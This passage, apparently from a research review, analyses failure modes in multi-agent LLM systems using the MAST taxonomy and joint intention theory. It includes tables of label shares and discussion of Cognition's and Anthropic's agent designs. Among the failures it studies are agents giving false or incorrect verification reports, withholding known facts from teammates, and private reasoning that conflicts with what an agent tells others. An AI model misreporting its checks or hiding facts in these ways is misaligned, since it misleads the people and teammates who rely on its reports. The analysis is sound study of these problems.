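The agents did unusually badly in ordinary discussions on these 18 tasks. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% on the whole benchmark, so the gains in the table are probably larger than a developer should expect elsewhere. But scores with full disclosure are close to perfect, which shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them.

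Full disclosure works here because each agent has only a few short facts. A programmer agent that has read hundreds of files can't put everything into one message. The structured discussion is more practical because agents are asked for only one or two facts at a time and aren't told that their information differs. The required objection probably helps too, because an agent looking for a problem with East Town is more likely to mention the supply truck.

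Simply telling agents to disagree is less reliable. One dissenting agent out of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the hand-written tasks from 23.3% to 49.2%, but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

### MAST's labels on newer models

In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to models including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi-K2 on ITBench, the test of technical support work. The overall figures in their diagram match, almost digit for digit, the shares that Cemri and colleagues published. Different models on different tasks are unlikely to produce nearly the same 14 percentages, so the diagram probably reproduces MAST's original figures, although the text presents them as new. The figures therefore shouldn't be treated as independent confirmation of MAST.

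The agents were also working alone. An agent without teammates can't ignore another agent's input, yet the overall figures include that failure.

The results for each model look more like new evidence. Incorrect verification (FM-3.3) appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For Kimi-K2, the figures were 83% and 43%. Step repetition (FM-1.3) was a poor sign of failure, appearing in 71% of Gemini's failed runs and 59% of its successful ones. Because agents working alone also make these mistakes, finding them in a team's trace is not by itself evidence that the team cooperated badly.

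Jha and colleagues addressed this problem by taking the record-keeping away from the language model. Their system, EoG, investigates a fault by examining one component of a computer network at a time. The model judges whether each component is healthy, is the source of the fault or is only showing symptoms of a problem elsewhere. Ordinary code stores these judgements. When a judgement changes, the code sends the new one to the neighbouring components' records and has the model reconsider its judgements of those components. This resembles a rule requiring an agent to withdraw a false report, except that the software carries it out. On average, EoG scored seven times as high as ordinary agents on a measure that requires correct diagnoses in most of the repeated runs. EoG also searches the network more systematically, so this comparison doesn't show how much the updates contributed.

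### One writer and a shared history

Some developers would rather reduce the need for teamwork than improve it. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argues for this approach on behalf of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. He imagines two agents building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent misunderstands and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the other makes a bird that doesn't move like the original.

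Giving both agents the original request might not prevent this, because earlier conversations and tool results can affect what the request means. Yan therefore recommends sharing full traces instead of individual messages. Even then, two agents working at the same time might choose incompatible visual styles, because each makes small decisions that the other can't see. His simplest solution is to have one agent do all the work in sequence, with another model summarising the history if it becomes too long.

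The post has no data, but CooperBench supports its main point, since single agents did better than pairs with every model. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* also cites Xu and colleagues (2026), who found that single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at a lower cost.

When only one agent makes changes, agents don't have to promise each other a parameter or agree on a default. But that agent can still forget what it learned or misread the customer's request. Summaries can cause the forgetting, and Yan acknowledges that it is hard to decide what they should keep.

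The argument is weaker for research tasks that split easily into separate searches. A day after Yan's post, Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* described a lead agent that sends other agents to search in parallel and report back. In the company's internal tests, this worked especially well for questions with several independent lines of inquiry. theaiengineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* puts the improvement at 90.2% and reports that the system processed 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. Some of the gain may come from reading more. The searching agents also depend on each other much less than two programmers do, because one agent's search can't overwrite another's.

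In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still advises against letting several agents write code in parallel without a manager, but he now recommends adding agents that review or advise a single writer. He reports that Devin's reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes Devin submits, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best if it hasn't seen the writer's history. Yan thinks this is partly because a shorter text is easier for the model to use, and partly because the reviewer has to work out the code's purpose for itself and so questions choices the writer took for granted.

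This qualifies the advice to share everything. Agents whose work has to fit together need to know each other's decisions, but an agent checking that work may do better without knowing them. The writer still needs the full history to reject review suggestions that conflict with the user's instructions. Yan's evidence comes from his own company's product, without a published comparison, but it is consistent with the earlier point that a second confirmation is valuable only if it is independent.

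Cognition also lets a manager agent divide larger jobs among several others, so the agents again need to work as a team. Yan writes that manager agents wrongly assume the agents they direct know what they know. By default, subordinates also don't report discoveries to the manager for it to pass on to the rest of the team. He attributes this to the models' training environments, which never required such communication.

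## Which of the fourteen failure modes the duties cover

Only two kinds of run that Cemri and colleagues describe in detail look like possible violations of the duties in joint intention theory. ChatDev's product officer closed a discussion before the chief executive had agreed, and the agents on AG2 stopped work on a solved problem about a market without submitting the answer. These are violations only if the agents knew the work was unfinished.

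The other runs fail the four-question test at different points. For example, the agents in the painter problem probably never shared the goal of agreeing on an answer, HyperAgent's Editor seems to have believed its own report, and the phone agent in AppWorld withheld a fact that was merely useful.

The researchers chose these runs to illustrate their labels, so the runs don't show how common violations are. The frequencies of the fourteen modes give a rough idea of that, although a label rarely records what an agent believed.

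### Repeated steps and restarted conversations

Step repetition (FM-1.3) is the most common mode, at 15.7% of all labels in the final version of the paper, while conversation reset (FM-2.1) accounts for only 2.2%. The two can easily occur together, since agents that restart a conversation often redo what they did the first time.

Suppose that HyperAgent's Navigator has found the function that contains a bug and has told the Planner where it is. A few messages later, the Planner asks it to find the function again. Let p be the statement that the team has located the function. By definition, a joint persistent goal can begin only while the agents mutually believe that p is false:

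JPG(Planner, Navigator, p) → MB(Planner, Navigator, ¬p)

The Navigator believes it has already found the function, so the two agents can't form a joint goal of finding it. The duty to report status applies only to joint goals, so the Navigator doesn't have to reply that it has found the function. The team's larger goal of fixing the bug gives it a good reason to say so, because a second search wastes time, but it breaks no duty if it searches again.

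Repetition can also result from a violation. If the Navigator had never reported the function's location, the Planner might have sent another agent to look for it. The Navigator would then have broken the duty to report status, but an annotator would notice the second search more easily than the missing message. Jha and colleagues found that agents with no teammates also repeat themselves, so most repetition probably has a simpler cause.

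A reset can do more damage, because the agents may lose results they had agreed on. Suppose a Student and an Assistant have settled on an equation, and the Assistant then introduces the problem as if for the first time. If the Assistant started over because it thought the equation could never lead to an answer, it privately believed their plan was impossible and had a duty to tell the Student. Jennings's joint responsibility model would cover this case more directly, because its agents commit to the plan separately from the goal. If the Assistant had instead lost the earlier messages, it had no such belief to report. But if the Student still remembered the equation, the duty to keep the action mutually known would give it reason to ask why they were starting again.

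### All fourteen modes

The table uses three verdicts. "If it knew" means that at least some of the conduct under the label breaks a duty if the agent knew the relevant fact, such as that the goal was still unmet. "With an added rule" means that the three duties don't require the missing act, but developers could add a teamwork rule that does. "No" means that the fault mainly concerns competence or memory, or that the trace doesn't establish what the agent believed.

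| Mode | Share of labels | Duty concerned | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-1.1 Disobey task specification | 11.8% | Persist | With an added rule | Agents may never have adopted the requirement, so they would have to confirm it with the user |
| FM-1.2 Disobey role specification | 1.5% | Persist, report status | If it knew | Some agents overstep their role by ending joint work alone |
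| FM-1.3 Step repetition | 15.7% | Report status | No | Redoing a finished step breaks no duty, though an earlier failure to report may have caused it |
| FM-1.4 Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | None | No | No duty requires an agent to remember |
| FM-1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | Report status | With an added rule | Agents need a stopping rule that all of them know |
| FM-2.1 Conversation reset | 2.2% | Report status, keep the action mutually known | If it knew | An agent that gives up on a shared plan must say so before starting over |
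| FM-2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Keep the action mutually known | If it knew | An agent that notices an unclear instruction should ask about it |
| FM-2.3 Task derailment | 7.4% | Persist | If it knew | An agent may not change objectives while it knows that the first is unmet |
| FM-2.4 Information withholding | 0.85% | Persist | With an added rule | The duty to report status doesn't extend to facts that are merely useful |
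| FM-2.5 Ignored other agent's input | 1.9% | None | With an added rule | No duty requires an agent to answer a teammate's contrary claim |
| FM-2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | Unclear | No | When words and actions conflict, the trace doesn't establish a belief |
| FM-3.1 Premature termination | 6.2% | Persist, report status | If it knew | One agent may not end joint work before all believe it is over |
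| FM-3.2 No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Persist | If it knew | An agent that accepted the job of checking may not stop when it knows it hasn't checked |
| FM-3.3 Incorrect verification | 9.1% | None | No | The agent usually believes that its check was good enough |

The modes marked "if it knew" make up 32.3% of the labels. Those that need an added rule make up about 27%, and the remaining modes about 41%.

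Sorting the modes by their names would give a different result. Only FM-1.5 and FM-3.1, which together make up 18.6% of failures, are plainly about when a joint goal may end. Asking for clarification, sharing information and listening to a teammate belong to a wider duty to help or to settle disagreements, and failures to do these things make up another 9.55%. Neither group would cover the remaining 72% or so of failures.

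The ribbon problem is the main reason to treat FM-1.5 as less covered by the duties, because the Assistant kept all three and still couldn't end the conversation. Failure to ask for clarification is more covered, because Levesque derived requests for clarification from joint intention. Task derailment and skipped checks are also partly covered, because an agent that knowingly leaves a shared job undone breaks the duty to persist.

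The 32.3% figure is probably too high because it is based on the assumption that every agent had the relevant knowledge. If agents had it in only half of these cases, the share would fall to about 16%.

### Three versions of the same taxonomy

The shares of individual modes changed a great deal as Cemri and colleagues revised the paper in 2025.

| Mode or verdict | First version, 151 traces | April version, over 200 traces | Final version, 1,642 traces |
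|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 11.5% | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 6.5% | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| Fail to ask for clarification | 2.1% | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| Information withholding | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.85% |
| Ignored other agent's input | 4.7% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 7.6% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 13.6% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| **All modes covered "if it knew"** | 32.5% | 36.3% | 32.3% |
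| **All modes covered "with an added rule"** | 32.5% | 22.6% | 27.0% |
| **All modes not covered** | 35.1% | 41.1% | 40.8% |

Adding different systems and tasks would explain only part of this. The first version's percentages are consistent with a total of 382 labels, including 23 for withholding and 18 for ignored input. The April percentages are consistent with 601 labels, including 10 for withholding and 1 for ignored input. Adding traces can't lower these counts, so the researchers must have either relabelled old traces or replaced them.

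The total for modes covered "if it knew" is much steadier, partly because changes in individual modes happened to offset each other. Failures to ask for clarification rose by more than nine percentage points between the first two versions, while resets, skipped checks and premature endings became less common. A developer deciding whether agents should ask more questions would have drawn very different conclusions from the two versions.

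### Mismatches that may be withholding

A reasoning-action mismatch (FM-2.6) can look much like information withholding (FM-2.4). For example, an agent might write in its private reasoning that a file is missing and then send its teammate a message that doesn't mention the file. An annotator could apply either label. Because FM-2.6 is about 15 times as common as FM-2.4 in the final version, relabeling even a small share of its cases as withholding would noticeably raise the FM-2.4 count.

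The revisions make some overlap plausible. Between the first version and the April one, the number of withholding labels fell by 13, while the number of mismatch labels rose from 29 to 84. If all 13 had become mismatches, they would have made up about 15% of the April mismatches. The published shares don't show that this happened, but the figure is a reasonable starting point.

Let f be the fraction of mismatches that are really withholding. The share of withholding is then

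0.85% + f × 13.2%

At f = 0.15 this comes to 2.8%, more than three times the published share, and at f = 0.5 it is 7.5%.

The effect on the verdicts depends on what the agents withheld. If half of the mismatches were cases of withholding facts that were merely useful, like the username in AppWorld, the share that needs an added rule would rise from about 27% to 34%. If in that half the agents hid that a joint goal was achieved or impossible, they would have broken the duty to report status, and the share covered "if it knew" would rise from 32.3% to 38.9%. Even if every mismatch were of this second kind, that share would reach only 45.5%.

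### From labels to failed runs

None of these percentages is the share of failures that the duties could have prevented, partly because a run can have several labels. The first version had about 2.5 labels per trace, and in the final version some modes often occur together, with correlations of up to 0.63.

The same share of labels is consistent with very different shares of traces. In the first version's counts, the modes covered "if it knew" received 124 labels across 151 traces. If no trace had more than one of these labels, 82% of the traces would contain a covered mode. If the labels were as concentrated as possible, only 35 traces (23%) would, since skipped or incomplete verification alone accounts for 35 labels.

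Stanford AIMS Lab's public dataset, *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, could help narrow this range. It records whether each of the fourteen modes appears in each of 1,242 traces, so anyone could count the traces that contain at least one covered mode. But OpenAI's o1 model assigned those labels, as it did for most of the traces in the paper.

The automated labels are least trustworthy for rare modes. The published accuracy, recall and precision for o1 imply that it wrongly marked a mode as present about 3% of the time when the mode was absent. If this error rate were the same for every mode, and withholding occurred in 1 of every 100 traces, o1 would find 77% of the real cases but produce nearly four false positives for each one it found. Only about a fifth of its withholding labels would then be correct. The errors probably aren't spread so evenly, but they could easily distort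 a share as small as 0.85%.

Other judge models might not settle the matter. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, compared additional judge models on the same runs and found they could disagree about the detailed causes of failure. Those judges saw only the team's final response and the correct answer, whereas o1 read the traces, so o1 had a better chance of finding the cause.

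Failure-mode labels are also common in successful runs. Cemri and colleagues compared outcomes for ChatDev and MetaGPT, and their percentages are consistent with 30 runs of each system.

| System | Outcome | Runs | Labels | Labels per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | Success | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| ChatDev | Failure | 20 | 27 | 1.35 |
| MetaGPT | Success | 12 | 13 | 1.08 |
| MetaGPT | Failure | 18 | 24 | 1.33 |

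Failed runs had only about 35% more labels than successful ones in ChatDev and 23% more in MetaGPT. Teams could evidently succeed despite many of the labelled faults, and would have gained little by avoiding them.

Finally, even a covered fault that did damage might have been hard to prevent. An agent can ignore a rule in its prompt, as the product officer did, and even if it follows the rule, its teammates may not use what it tells them. The task may also have another fault that would have made it fail anyway.

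### The evidence on withholding

Withholding appeared only in failed runs in this comparison, which would make it a promising target despite its rarity. But the percentages fit just one failed run of ChatDev and one of MetaGPT. If withholding had no effect on the outcome, the chance that both runs would be failures is

(20/30) × (18/30) = 0.4

The pattern would arise by chance 40% of the time. If the overall proportion of failures stayed the same, withholding would have to appear in about seven runs, all of them failures, for that probability to fall below 5%. Withholding may occur almost only in failed runs, but these data barely support that claim.

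Larger samples also suggest that such labels are rare. Pitre and colleagues sorted 3,211 failed debates into 26 detailed kinds of failure, and poor information sharing and refusal to revise an answer were among the rarest. On average, a sample of 50 of these debates contained 80.8% of the kinds, and a sample of 500 contained 95.4%. A comparison of 60 runs can therefore easily miss a rare failure or catch it only once or twice.

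Withholding may be rare partly because the agents have little to withhold. Agents in a debate usually answer the same question, and ChatDev's agents all receive the customer's request. A catalogue built from tasks like those of Li and colleagues, in which each agent has private facts, would probably contain much more withholding.

### Different systems, models and employers

A mode's share also depends on which systems the researchers ran. On Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, FM-1.5 was nearly universal in ChatDev and rare in MetaGPT. In a sample with equal numbers of runs from each, it would appear in about half, which is far from the rate in either system. A shared stopping rule might help ChatDev a lot but make almost no difference to MetaGPT.

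Changing the model can also matter, as the gap between Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B showed, and different models fail in different ways. *MAESTRO* found that Gemini-2.5-flash-lite often abstained when uncertain and returned an empty output. In a team, an empty message would leave the other agents unsure whether the sender had given up on the goal or still meant to continue. Another model might confidently pass on a wrong answer, much as HyperAgent's Editor did with its false report.

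The agents in all of these systems were built to work for the same user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep private information and serve different people or organisations, and compares their failure modes with MAST's. Some are the same in both, such as delegating work and then not using the result, which corresponds to ignored input in MAST. Others, such as failing to ask for clarification, are more serious in this setting. Some have no counterpart in MAST, such as never discovering that another agent has a useful ability. In others, the same act can be loyal to one party and fail another.

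This last kind would change some of the verdicts. Suppose one agent is buying a car for its user and another is selling it for a dealer. If the buyer's agent doesn't reveal the most its user would pay, an annotator could call this information withholding, since the figure would affect the seller's decisions. But the two agents share at most the goal of reaching a deal, which the buyer's agent can pursue without revealing its user's limit. A rule requiring agents to share every useful fact would make the buyer's agent betray its user. The duty to report status is safer here, because the agent only has to tell the seller if a deal has become impossible.
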